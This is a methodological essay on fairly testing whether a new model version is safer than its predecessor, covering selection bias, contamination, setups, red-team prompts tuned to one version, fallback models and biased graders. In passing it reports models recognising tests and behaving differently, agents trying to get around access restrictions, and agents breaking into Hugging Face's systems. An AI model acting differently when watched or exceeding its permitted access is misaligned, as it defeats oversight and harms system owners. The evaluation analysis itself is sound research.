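Even an unchanged model would seem to improve. Suppose that, in a pool of 10,000 prompts, a model always fails 100 and fails another 1,000 one time in ten. A single run records about 200 failures, half of each kind. If the same model answers those 200 prompts again, it fails the first 100 but only about 10 of the others. Its failure rate seems to drop from 100 percent to 55 percent, and all 90 or so discordant items favour the second run. In general, if q_i is the probability of failing prompt *i*, the expected failure rate on the second run is about

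Σ q_i² / Σ q_i,

summed over the whole pool. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some of the recorded failures were bad luck, and the bad luck doesn't carry over to the next run.

The developer can correct for this selection by running the old version again on the selected prompts and discarding the scores used to select them. Under the null hypothesis that the two versions behave identically on every prompt, their fresh scores are exchangeable no matter how the developer picked the prompts, so the exact test of that hypothesis is valid again.

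Requiring repeated failures also reduces the role of luck. One criterion for the hard subset of *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of models that check medical reasoning, was that GPT-4o-mini had answered the original question wrongly eight times out of eight. A question that it gets wrong half the time would have only a 1 in 256 chance of meeting that criterion. But a stricter filter also concentrates the set on one model's lasting weaknesses, which a rerun can't remove.

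### Weaknesses that remain after a rerun

Suppose the old version fails half the time on 5 percent of the prompts in a pool, and the new version never fails on them. Another 5 percent have the reverse pattern, and both versions are always safe on the rest. Each version fails 2.5 percent of the time overall.

The developer runs the old version once on 12,000 prompts from this pool and builds a benchmark from the 300 or so that it fails, all of which are of the first kind. The developer then collects new answers to the benchmark from both versions. The old version fails about 150 prompts and the new one fails none, so the p-value is around 10^−45. Even a benchmark of 20 such prompts would give a significant result 98 percent of the time.

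The test is right about these items, since the new version really is safer on them. It is wrong about the pool, because the prompts on which the new version is less safe never got into the benchmark. The expected failures in a fresh run on all 12,000 prompts show where they went:

| Old version's result on the first run | Prompts | Old version's failures | New version's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
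| Failed | 300 | 150 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| Passed | 11,700 | 150 (1.3%) | 300 (2.6%) |
| Whole pool | 12,000 | 300 (2.5%) | 300 (2.5%) |

If the developer had instead drawn 300 prompts at random from the pool, the exact test would have rejected only 2.7 percent of the time.

Real models' weaknesses rarely divide so neatly, but experiments have found the same kind of bias. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models to filter out the easy items from four tests, then scored all the models on the remaining items. Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, but hardest for the model that did the filtering. That model's rank never improved, and it dropped several places unless it was already near the bottom. The scored models were trained separately from the copies used for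 filtering, so the drop can't be explained by reusing items that the filtering copy had failed by chance.

Selecting failures also collects items that the grader marks incorrectly. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong every time. For this reason, *CoverBench* (2024), a benchmark for checking claims against evidence, avoided selecting items based on model mistakes. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models left more items on which human annotators disagreed. Rerunning an item doesn't help if the grader repeats its mistake, so someone should read the selected items before they enter the benchmark.

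### Two regressions of "low statistical significance"

The main safety comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) uses a benchmark built around cases in which OpenAI's existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". Each score is the share of responses that the grader did not mark as unsafe. In March 2026, OpenAI described the declines in the scores for graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour as having "low statistical significance". Two months later, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave new scores for the same two versions.

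| Category | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 Instant, March card | Change (points) | Change in May card (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence (later "gore") | 0.852 to 0.781 | −7.1 | +10.1 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.965 to 0.926 | −3.9 | −3.4 |
| Sexual content | 0.926 to 0.866 | −6.0 | −8.3 |
| Self-harm | 0.923 to 0.895 | −2.8 | −5.2 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.832 to 0.921 | +8.9 | −2.0 |

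One of the two doubtful regressions became an improvement, and the other stayed about the same size. The largest improvement in the March card became a small decline.

A reader can work out the size of each change from the March card but can't test it. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, the number that only one version failed (the discordant items), or the name of the test. Suppose the graphic violence category had 100 prompts, and GPT-5.2 Instant failed about 15 and GPT-5.3 Instant about 22. If GPT-5.3 failed every prompt that GPT-5.2 did, the discordant items would split 7 to 0, and p would be 0.016. If the two versions failed entirely different prompts, the split would be 22 to 15, and p would be 0.32.

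The card also doesn't show which version the selection favours. The "existing models" may include GPT-5.2 Instant, or they may all be older. If the prompts were chosen partly because GPT-5.2 failed them, the benchmark favours GPT-5.3. The regressions would then be more worrying than the scores suggest, and the improvements less impressive. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reported "statistically significant improvements" in two categories of a benchmark built the same way. Selection can produce such improvements even if the new version is no safer overall.

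Scores from different cards are also hard to compare. On nonviolent illicit content, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.853 in its own card, 0.656 in the March card and 0.907 in the May card. OpenAI warns that values may vary slightly because it retests the latest version of each older model, but these differences are large. The prompts, the grader or the model may have changed.

The May card is more informative because it names the exact paired McNemar test and marks significant changes. It still gives no counts, though they can be worked out in one category. On extremism, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 1.000 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.943, a change the card does not mark as significant. GPT-5.3 never failed, so the two versions differed only on prompts that GPT-5.5 failed. Six such failures would have been significant at the 5 percent level, so there were at most five. If each version answered each prompt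 once, only a total of 53 prompts would fit that limit, these two scores and GPT-5.2's 0.981. GPT-5.5 would then have failed three prompts, which gives the drop of 5.7 points and a p-value of 0.25.

### Training on the test items

Choosing items because the old version failed them makes them unusually hard for that version. Training can also bias the comparison, because a version trained on the items will find them unusually easy. Suppose both versions fail 5 percent of fresh prompts, but the new version was trained on the 300 benchmark prompts and passes them all. The old version fails about 15, so p = 2/2^15, or about 0.00006. Rerunning both versions would not remove the difference, because the new version does handle these prompts safely. If only the old version had been trained on them, the benchmark would make the new version look less safe.

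Close copies can have much the same effect as exact duplicates, so the developer has to keep whole item families out of the training data.

Selection and training can also combine to favour the new version, since a developer who finds a failure has good reason to add the prompt to the benchmark and to train on it. Published benchmarks are also more likely to appear in the newer version's training data, which is usually more recent. OpenAI calls one set of biology questions in the May card "uncontaminated" because it created them in-house with a partner and never published them. That keeps the questions out of data collected from the web, but a developer also has to keep them out of its own training sets.

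### Retiring the easy items

Developers also stop using tests that have become too easy. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes this as the usual life cycle of a benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, accuracy rose from about 34 percent on release to 96.8 percent. OpenAI said in its GPT-5 card that it would soon stop publishing results from its older standard safety set and use a harder one.

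Dropping the prompts that the old version passes, before testing the new version on them, leaves only the old version's failures, so new kinds of failure can go unseen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company dropped two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent models have saturated them. One of those tests covered attacks through connectors, on which the May card gives scores of 0.561 for GPT-5.1 Instant and 0.992 for its successor. Newer tests cover the same general risk, but they might miss a later model becoming vulnerable to the old attacks again.

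Dropping prompts that both versions have passed is safer. In the running example, this would leave 18 prompts and the p-value would still be 0.035. But the gap in failure rates would rise from 3 percentage points to 50, so the developer should report the rates for all 300 prompts.

### Filters that treat both versions alike

Some filtering is necessary, because an AI agent that can't install software will never install malicious software, however careless it is. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore paired each of 212 risky coding tasks with a "capability twin", a harmless task that requires much the same work. They ran each model several times on both tasks in each pair, using different harnesses (the programs that let a model edit files and run commands).

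The comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 included only the 719 of 848 combinations of task and harness in which both models completed the harmless twin in all four runs. Only Opus 4.6 caused verified harm at least once in 227 of these combinations, only Opus 4.8 did in 7, and both did in 176.

Combinations that share a task are related, so the exact test should swap the two versions' results for a whole task at a time. The published totals don't show how the 234 discordant combinations divide among tasks, but even if they fell in as few tasks as possible, the p-value would be far below one in a trillion.

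Filtering each model separately would have given the two models different tests. Opus 4.6 qualified on 768 combinations and Opus 4.8 on 769, but at least 49 of each model's combinations were missing from the other's list. Under the joint rule, which applies the same requirement to both models, swapping the labels "4.6" and "4.8" would leave the same 719 combinations. A filter with this property keeps the sign-flip test exact under the identical-behaviour null, even when the selection depends on the scored responses.

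The result still applies only to work that both models can do. Feng and colleagues point out that a model may fail a harmless twin because it refuses the task, not because it lacks the skill. Suppose an old version refuses the harmless twins of 40 sensitive tasks out of 200. It is safe on all 40 risky tasks, while the new version causes harm on 10. On the other 160, the old version causes harm on 12 and the new one on 6. Over all 200 tasks, the new version is worse, with 16 harmful results to 12. After the filter, the new version looks safer, with 6 harmful results to 12, because the filter removes the tasks on which the old version's caution prevented harm.

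### Equal-looking rules that still favour one version

Even pooling the failures of both versions can mislead if the developer then reruns the prompts. Suppose the old version always fails 100 prompts in a pool of 10,000, and the new version fails each of a different 1,000 one time in ten. Both fail about 100 prompts per run. The developer collects the about 200 failures from one run of each and tests both versions on them again. This time the old version fails 100 prompts and the new one about 10.

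The original scores would have given the right answer here, because pooling both versions' failures drops only the prompts that both versions passed. So the developer should discard the original scores if the items were chosen from only one version's failures, but if they were chosen from both versions' failures, the original scores are the better basis for a claim about the pool.

A selection rule that treats every model on a panel alike can still favour a model outside it. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) accepted a question only if at most three of five current models answered it correctly. If the old version is on such a panel and the new one isn't, the questions will tend to target the old version's weaknesses.

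Using a third model to choose the items avoids this problem only if that model is about equally related to both versions. Feng and colleagues calibrated their tasks with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, usually aiming for tasks on which it caused harm. That could make Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from the same generation, look worse in comparison with the newer Qwen3.8-27B. In that comparison, only the older model caused harm in 310 combinations and only the newer one in 5. The calibration is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the Opus models show a similar pattern. But Feng and colleagues also drew on user reports of problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and some of those reports may concern older Claude models.

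### Choosing items that favour neither version

The most reliable protection is to draw the items at random from a defined pool before either version has answered any of them, and to keep them out of training. If that isn't possible, the developer can at least fix the list before the new version runs. *World Agent* (2026), which tests whether models can keep a simulated world running, chose its nine-case subset using the results of three reference models, before six others had run. Comparisons among those six therefore don't rely on cases chosen for how any of the six performed. Comparisons with the reference models are less secure, although using the subset changed the two average scores the paper reports by only 0.011 and 0.020.

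If items are written after training ends, the new version can't have trained on them. OpenAI did this for a test of whether GPT-6 Astra respects warnings and access restrictions. Astra tried to get around them in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But developers can still choose new items that target weaknesses they saw in earlier models. For example, OpenAI designed another test, which tempts agents to attack the evaluation's own infrastructure, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

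The developer can keep the known failures and still compare the versions fairly overall by adding a random sample of the other prompts and reporting the two groups separately. The known failures show whether the update fixed old problems, and the random sample can reveal new ones. To estimate each version's overall failure rate, the developer weights its rate in each group by that group's share of the pool. In the table above, known failures were 2.5 percent of the pool, so the old version's overall rate is 0.025 × 50% + 0.975 × 1.28%, or 2.5 percent, the same as the new version's. The random sample may need to be large, since the new version would fail on only about 8 of 300 such prompts and the old version on about 4.

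The contrast group has to be a random sample. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, chose grammar items mainly because at least two of five panel models had gotten them wrong, and models scored near chance on them. The same models scored 0.68 to 0.94 on a comparison set of ordinary errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that set contained only items that at most one panel model had gotten wrong, so it was easier than a random sample would have been.

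*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of models used as judges, used two hard subsets. The first, which the paper calls "by construction biased", consisted of 245 items that at least one of the seven judges under test had got wrong. For the second, another model rewrote ordinary items to make them harder, without using the judges' errors, and produced 139 usable ones. If one judge leads another on both subsets, selection on the judges' own errors is less likely to explain the lead.

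OpenAI reports separate results for challenging and representative prompts in the GPT-5.5 card. For the representative prompts, it took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply. Even these prompts may not be neutral, because GPT-5.4 wrote the earlier replies and its users decided what to ask next. When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 write new final replies too, the failure rates differed from those in the original conversations, so GPT-5.5's rates are best compared with the rates for GPT-5.4's new replies. Once the new version has its own traffic, a developer could make the prompts more neutral by drawing half the conversations from each version.

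## What if the prompts or running conditions differ between versions?

Each response depends on the whole procedure that produced it: the model, its system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), tools, sampling settings, reasoning budget, retry rule and the date of the run. The sign-flip test compares these whole procedures, so if anything besides the model differs between versions, a rejection can be correct without showing that the model changed.

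A difference in retry rules can by itself create a gap in failure rates. Suppose that under either version each attempt at a prompt has an independent 2 percent chance of a harmful response. The old version made one attempt per prompt. The new version runs in updated software that allows three, and the grader records a failure if any of them is harmful. The new version's failure rate is then 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent, compared with 2 percent for the old version. This gap is larger than the one in the running example, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

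### The model or the deployed system

A developer may want to measure the effect of changing the model while holding everything else fixed, or to compare the whole new system with the old one, each with its own prompt, tools and settings. A business that will put the new model into its own product needs the first comparison. Someone deciding whether to release the whole system needs the second, which should include the different prompts.

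The two answers can differ a lot. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, both without a system prompt and on claude.ai, the company's chat product. The table shows the share of responses that helped with the requested harm.

| Model | No system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
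| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's failure rate was 2.27 points higher than Fable 5's, but on claude.ai the gap was 0.01 points. Fable 5.1 was also less safe than Opus 5 in one setup and safer in the other.

Now suppose a developer had compared Fable 5 without a prompt to Fable 5.1 on claude.ai. The failure rate would have dropped by 2.59 points, and there are two ways to split that drop:

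model first, then setup: +2.27 − 4.86 = −2.59

setup first, then model: −2.60 + 0.01 = −2.59

The model's share is +2.27 points in the first line and +0.01 in the second, so it has no single effect that holds in every setup. (Even the 0.01 may not be the model's alone. The card specifies the claude.ai prompt for Fable 5.1, and Fable 5 may have run with an older one.)

To get all four numbers, the developer has to run both versions in both setups on the same items. The sign-flip test can then compare any two of the four combinations. It can also test whether the gap between versions depends on the setup, but only approximately, as with severity scores, because the difference between the two gaps can range from −2 to +2 on each item.

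Sending both versions the same request doesn't quite keep the setup the same either. Xu and Wu set reasoning effort to "medium" for every model, but on the olympiad problems GPT-5.4 averaged 7,653 tokens (short pieces of text) per response and GPT-5.5 averaged 3,705. Defaults can also change between versions. Gray Swan, a company that tests Anthropic's models, found that some of its runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the newer models turn it on unless a request turns it off. In a computer-use test with the corrected settings, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18 percent of attempts with thinking and 3.57 percent without.

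Testing at a single setting can also miss a real change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the copies reasoned before answering, those trained on up to three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A test with reasoning on would correctly find no difference at that setting, but that result would not hold if an operator later turned reasoning off to save money. Kaplan caused these changes deliberately in a small model, so testing at one setting may miss less after an ordinary update.

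### How far a setup can move the score

Gringras's scaffold experiment shows how much a safety score can depend on the setup. Six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) answered 2,617 cases from four benchmarks, both directly and through each of three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored responses after exclusions. On average, 75.9 percent of responses were safe with direct use, 75.1 percent with the ReAct scaffold, 75.0 percent with the multi-agent one and 68.6 percent with map-reduce.

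Much of the map-reduce loss seems to come from how the test works. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the copies of the model that worked on separate parts of a task rarely saw the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 cases and five models. Four recovered 40 to 91 percent of what they had lost, but Llama 4 recovered nothing.

Gringras then gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the share of safe answers by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ, but lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and grading.

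Changing the setup moved some models' scores more than others, so the gap between two models depends on the setup, even when both are run in the same one. The table shows the percentage of sycophancy questions on which each model resisted agreeing with the user. The first two columns come from the main experiment, with about 500 questions, and the last two from the format experiment, with 70.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
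|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 29.3 |

Opus leads GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points in direct use and trails it by 13.6 under map-reduce. In the format experiment, GPT-5.2 leads by 15 points when the questions are multiple-choice, and Opus leads by 15 when they are open-ended. Which model does better on multiple-choice questions also differs between the two experiments, probably because the second used far fewer of them.

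The wording of instructions also matters. In another experiment, three scaffolds made the same number of calls to the model but used increasingly forceful instructions to check for bias. The mildest wording never changed BBQ accuracy by more than 4 points. The most forceful wording lowered it for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral, mostly because the models too often answered that the passage didn't contain the answer.

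These results probably overstate the problem for a developer comparing two versions of one model. The six models come from different companies, and versions of the same model may react more alike. "Safe" also has a broad meaning here, because on 375 of the 500 refusal items the safe response is to help with a harmless request. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, although the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points without that model. Still, a developer can't assume that a gap measured in one setup will hold in another.

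### Prompts tuned to the old version

Testers who try to make a model misbehave adjust their prompts until something works on that model. When those prompts fail on a new version, the new version may be safer, or the prompts may just fit it less well.

Suppose a search finds a working prompt in 60 of 100 scenarios, whichever version it targets, but only half of those prompts also work on the other version. With prompts tuned to the old version, the old version fails 60 times and the new one 30. The discordant items split 30 to 0 in the new version's favour, and the p-value is about two in a billion. With prompts tuned to the new version, the result is reversed. Rerunning the old version doesn't correct for the tuning, because the old version really is weaker against prompts tuned to it.

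Anthropic describes this asymmetry in a Gray Swan benchmark built from public competitions. Models that contestants targeted usually do worse on it because the attacks are often tailored to them. Anthropic therefore reports scores only for models that contestants did not target.

A fairer comparison runs the same search, with the same budget, separately against each version and treats the search as part of the procedure being tested. Each scenario then gives a pair of results whose labels the test can swap. The conclusion still depends on how good the search is. In a coding test, one automated attacker succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts on Opus 5 (with thinking) and 9.26 percent on Fable 5.1. A stronger version succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts on Opus 5 and 56.87 percent on Fable 5.1, so Opus 5 became the more vulnerable of the two. Gray Swan had trained the first attacker against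 earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so its low success rates may partly reflect a poor fit to the new models.

### Versions that recognize the test

A model that can tell a safety test from ordinary use may behave differently in each. The sign-flip test is still exact for comparing behaviour on the benchmark, but its result is weaker evidence about deployment if one version recognizes safety tests more often than the other.

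Let *a* be the share of test prompts that a version recognizes, *t* its failure rate on those, and *d* its failure rate on prompts it takes to be real. The measured failure rate is

a × t + (1 − a) × d.

Suppose both versions fail on 1 percent of the prompts they recognize as tests (t) and 5 percent of those they don't (d), but the old version recognizes 20 percent of the prompts and the new one 70 percent. The measured failure rate falls from 4.2 to 2.2 percent. If neither version mistakes real conversations for tests, both fail 5 percent of the time with real users.

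Models differ in how well they recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detect evaluations better, so an update that makes a model larger may also change how often it recognizes the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and followed one family, Olmo 3, through its stages of training. In all six, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity ranked a random test prompt above a random real one more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

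For commercial models, developers mostly report what the model writes. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated scenarios per model and found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, speculated about being in a test about as often as earlier models. But when Anthropic examined an early snapshot's internal activity, it also found cases in which the snapshot seemed to treat a conversation as a test without saying so. In some of these cases, the snapshot seemed to think the test was about refusing, and complied anyway. Recognizing a test can therefore raise the measured failure rate as well as lower it.

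Researchers don't agree on how much this matters in practice. An outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. But Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks have little effect on what reasoning models do. In Kaplan's own experiments, the most test-like questions showed as much change as the others.

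A developer can at least measure how well each version recognizes evaluations and report it beside the failure rates. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides an open tool that estimates this, as well as how recognizable a given benchmark is. If the two versions differ a lot in recognition, prompts taken from real conversations are a better basis for a claim about deployment.

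### When another model answers

Sometimes the model named in the results didn't write the response. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that screened prompts on cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's apps passed flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. The API returned a refusal instead, unless the tester turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

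Testers handled the fallback answers in different ways. Artificial Analysis counted them as Fable 5's own on about 8 percent of its tasks. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Its overall index was nearly the same either way (75.14 or 74.92 percent), but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 dropped from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, and from second place to 94th, when refusals counted as failures. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported separate pass rates for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone (22.8 percent) and those that Opus 4.8 helped with (17.6 percent).

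In a safety test the scoring problem is reversed, because refusing a harmful request counts as safe. A version with strict classifiers can therefore look very safe even if the underlying model is not. Fallbacks can also make a system look worse. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, because the older fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

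The comparison can also end up mostly measuring a third model. In the test with the weaker coding attacker, attacks succeeded in 9.26 percent of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 9.70 percent on Fable 5. But Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99 percent of those sent to Fable 5, so the test nearly compared Opus 4.8 with itself. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. That is encouraging, although the classifiers may have let through mainly the milder attacks.

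A developer making a claim about the deployed system should score whatever the user receives, but one making a claim about the model can drop every prompt that either version passed to another model. In the running example, suppose this removes 8 of the 12 items that count against the new version and none of the 3 that count against the old. The split becomes 4 to 3, and the p-value rises from 0.035 to 1. The developer then has good evidence that the new system is less safe, but not that the new model is, at least on the prompts both versions answered themselves.

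All this requires a record of which model answered each prompt. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the newest model in the line still passes many flagged queries to less capable ones. In another case, Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses mistakenly attributed to Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had written them.

### Rerunning the old version

The versions may also have been run on different dates. Xu and Wu changed only the model's name in their requests, but they collected every response from GPT-5.4 first, then GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, between 30 July and 13 August 2026. Because they randomized the order of requests only within each model's phase, shuffling the version labels can't separate the effect of the version from the effect of the date. A general change in the service would hardly explain why hundreds of items improved while others got worse, but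 it could account for part of the change in average scores.

Providers can update the model behind a name without telling anyone, so a developer should request a fixed, dated version wherever one is available. Kaplan describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

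Reusing the old version's published score is riskier still, because the test may have changed since. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic revised an internal test in which an automated attacker tries to get around a model's cybersecurity safeguards. It removed two tasks, added seven, improved the isolation of the test environment, replaced the model that checks for cheating, and standardized on eight runs per model. It then ran Fable 5.1 on the revised test, reran Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. If it had compared Fable 5.1's new score with Fable 5's old one, nobody could have told whether a difference came from the model or from the changes to the test.

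Published scores also usually come without the item-by-item results that the sign-flip test needs. If the developer in the running example knew only that the old version had failed 6 of 300 prompts, the best exact option would be to treat the two sets of results as separate samples. Fisher's exact test, which does this, gives a p-value of 0.073, compared with 0.035 from the paired test.

Rerunning the old version on the same items solves these problems, but timing can still bias the comparison if all the old version's runs come first. Suppose a fault in the service raises every model's failure rate from 2 to 5 percent overnight. If the old version runs on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, the exact test on 300 prompts will, about four times in ten, wrongly indicate that the new version is less safe. If the developer instead runs both versions on each prompt close together, in an order chosen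 by coin toss, the fault affects both about equally and the p-value stays valid.

If the provider has retired the old version, the developer can instead rerun a third model that was tested alongside it and is still available unchanged. If the third model's results on the same prompts have shifted, the service, the test or the grader has probably changed, and the old scores are a poor baseline. If they haven't shifted, the comparison is more credible, though this check would miss a change that affected only the old version's runs.

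## What if the grader treats the two versions differently?

The sign-flip test uses only the recorded grades. Two equally safe versions can answer the same prompts under the same conditions and still get different grades because the grader is stricter with one of them.

### Errors that are the same for both versions

A grader can miss a true failure or wrongly flag a safe response. Call the share of true failures that it flags its catch rate, and the share of safe responses that it flags its false-flag rate. A version's measured failure rate is then

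true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-flag rate.

Suppose the grader catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe responses, whichever version wrote them. If the old version truly fails 2 percent of prompts and the new one 5 percent, the measured rates are about 2.8 and 5.5 percent. The true gap of 3 points shrinks to 3 × (0.90 − 0.01), or 2.67 points.

Errors of this kind don't create false differences, because two versions that behave identically still get exchangeable grades. They reduce power, however, because they shrink the gap and add discordant items in both directions. With the running example's true failure pattern, independent grading errors raise the number of prompts needed for 80 percent power from about 428 to about 710. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* similarly states that, in medical trials, errors in a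 yes-or-no outcome bias the estimated effect towards zero if they are unrelated to the treatment and to other errors.

### Errors that depend on the version

Now suppose both versions truly fail 3 percent of prompts and the grader catches 90 percent of the failures of each. But it wrongly flags 1 percent of the old version's safe responses and 5 percent of the new one's, perhaps because the new version writes longer answers with more warnings in them. The expected measured rates are

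old: 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0367

new: 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0755

or 3.7 and 7.6 percent. This gap of 3.9 points is larger than the one in the running example, and all of it comes from the grader. If both versions truly fail the same prompts and the grading errors are otherwise independent, the exact test on 300 prompts rejects nearly three times in four. With 3,000 prompts it would almost always reject.

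The test is still exact for the recorded grades. Its null hypothesis is that the two versions' grades have the same distribution. That hypothesis is false when the grader treats the versions differently, so rejecting it is correct, but the rejection doesn't show that the new version is less safe.

When failures are rare, false flags distort the measured failure rate more than missed failures do, because there are far more safe responses to misgrade. If the grader's catch rate for the new version dropped from 90 to 50 percent, the measured rate would fall by only 1.2 points. Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* show a similar pattern. When the test for infection never gave a false positive and missed cases equally often in both groups, the bias was negligible. When it missed cases more often in one group, the estimate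 shifted up or down depending on the group. A false-positive rate of just 1 percent in both groups always biased the estimate noticeably towards no effect.

### A changed grader

The easiest way to get unequal errors is to change the grader between versions, for example by updating the grading model or rewording its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured the effect of wording alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six models' responses to the 400 HarmBench prompts under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2 and 5.2 percent. Two of the sets had the same structure and gave the grader the same kind of expert persona, but DeepSeek's rate was 13.3 percent under one and 33.3 percent under the other.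 A developer who switched from the first to the second between versions could measure a 20-point rise even if the responses were identical.

Giving the grader identically worded instructions for both versions prevents this, but the result can still depend on which wording the developer picked. With one wording, GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Sonnet 4.6 (7.9 percent vs. 5.8 percent), and with another it had a lower one (15.0 percent vs. 16.8 percent). Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which result is right. Much of the disagreement was about copyright, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any of the other six categories.

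### Models that grade themselves or their relatives

The grader also changes with the version if each model grades its own work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known software vulnerabilities. A model has to write an exploit that captures a secret, and a judge then decides whether the exploit used the intended vulnerability. The judge is always "the same model that is being evaluated", so both the model and the judge differ when the card compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.

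The effect is probably limited, because a lenient judge can't pass a run in which the model failed to capture the secret. According to the card, the judging procedure was also validated against expert-audited runs. But a more lenient judge would confirm more of the successful exploits, and validation with one judge model doesn't automatically apply to another. Using the same judge to review the saved runs of both models would remove this doubt.

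Results from medicine show how misleading self-grading can be. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, and then had each model score and rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. From their averages, one can work out how two OpenAI models compare on a scale of 0 to 5:

| Who graded the answers | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
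|---|---|---|
| The seven other models | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| The model itself | 3.7 | 4.4 |

Terra is ahead when others do the grading and well behind when each model grades itself. Terra gave its own answers low scores but ranked them 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, so it may simply be a strict scorer. Self-grading therefore mixes favouritism with differences in strictness.

Using one grader for both versions removes differences in strictness but not favouritism. In a study by Ansari and colleagues, all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced this gap by only 0.09 places, so they were probably responding to style rather than names. The two answers from a judge's own model family gained 1.27 places on average, although that figure includes the judge's own answer.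 The judges rated quality, not safety, and the researchers have not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' views.

Favouritism also appears in pass-or-fail grading against clear rules. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas", to establish which answers had failed. Some judges were over 50 percent more likely to mark a failed requirement as met when the answer was their own. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that penalize bad behaviour were more vulnerable than those that reward good behaviour, which is a worry for safety tests. Using a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

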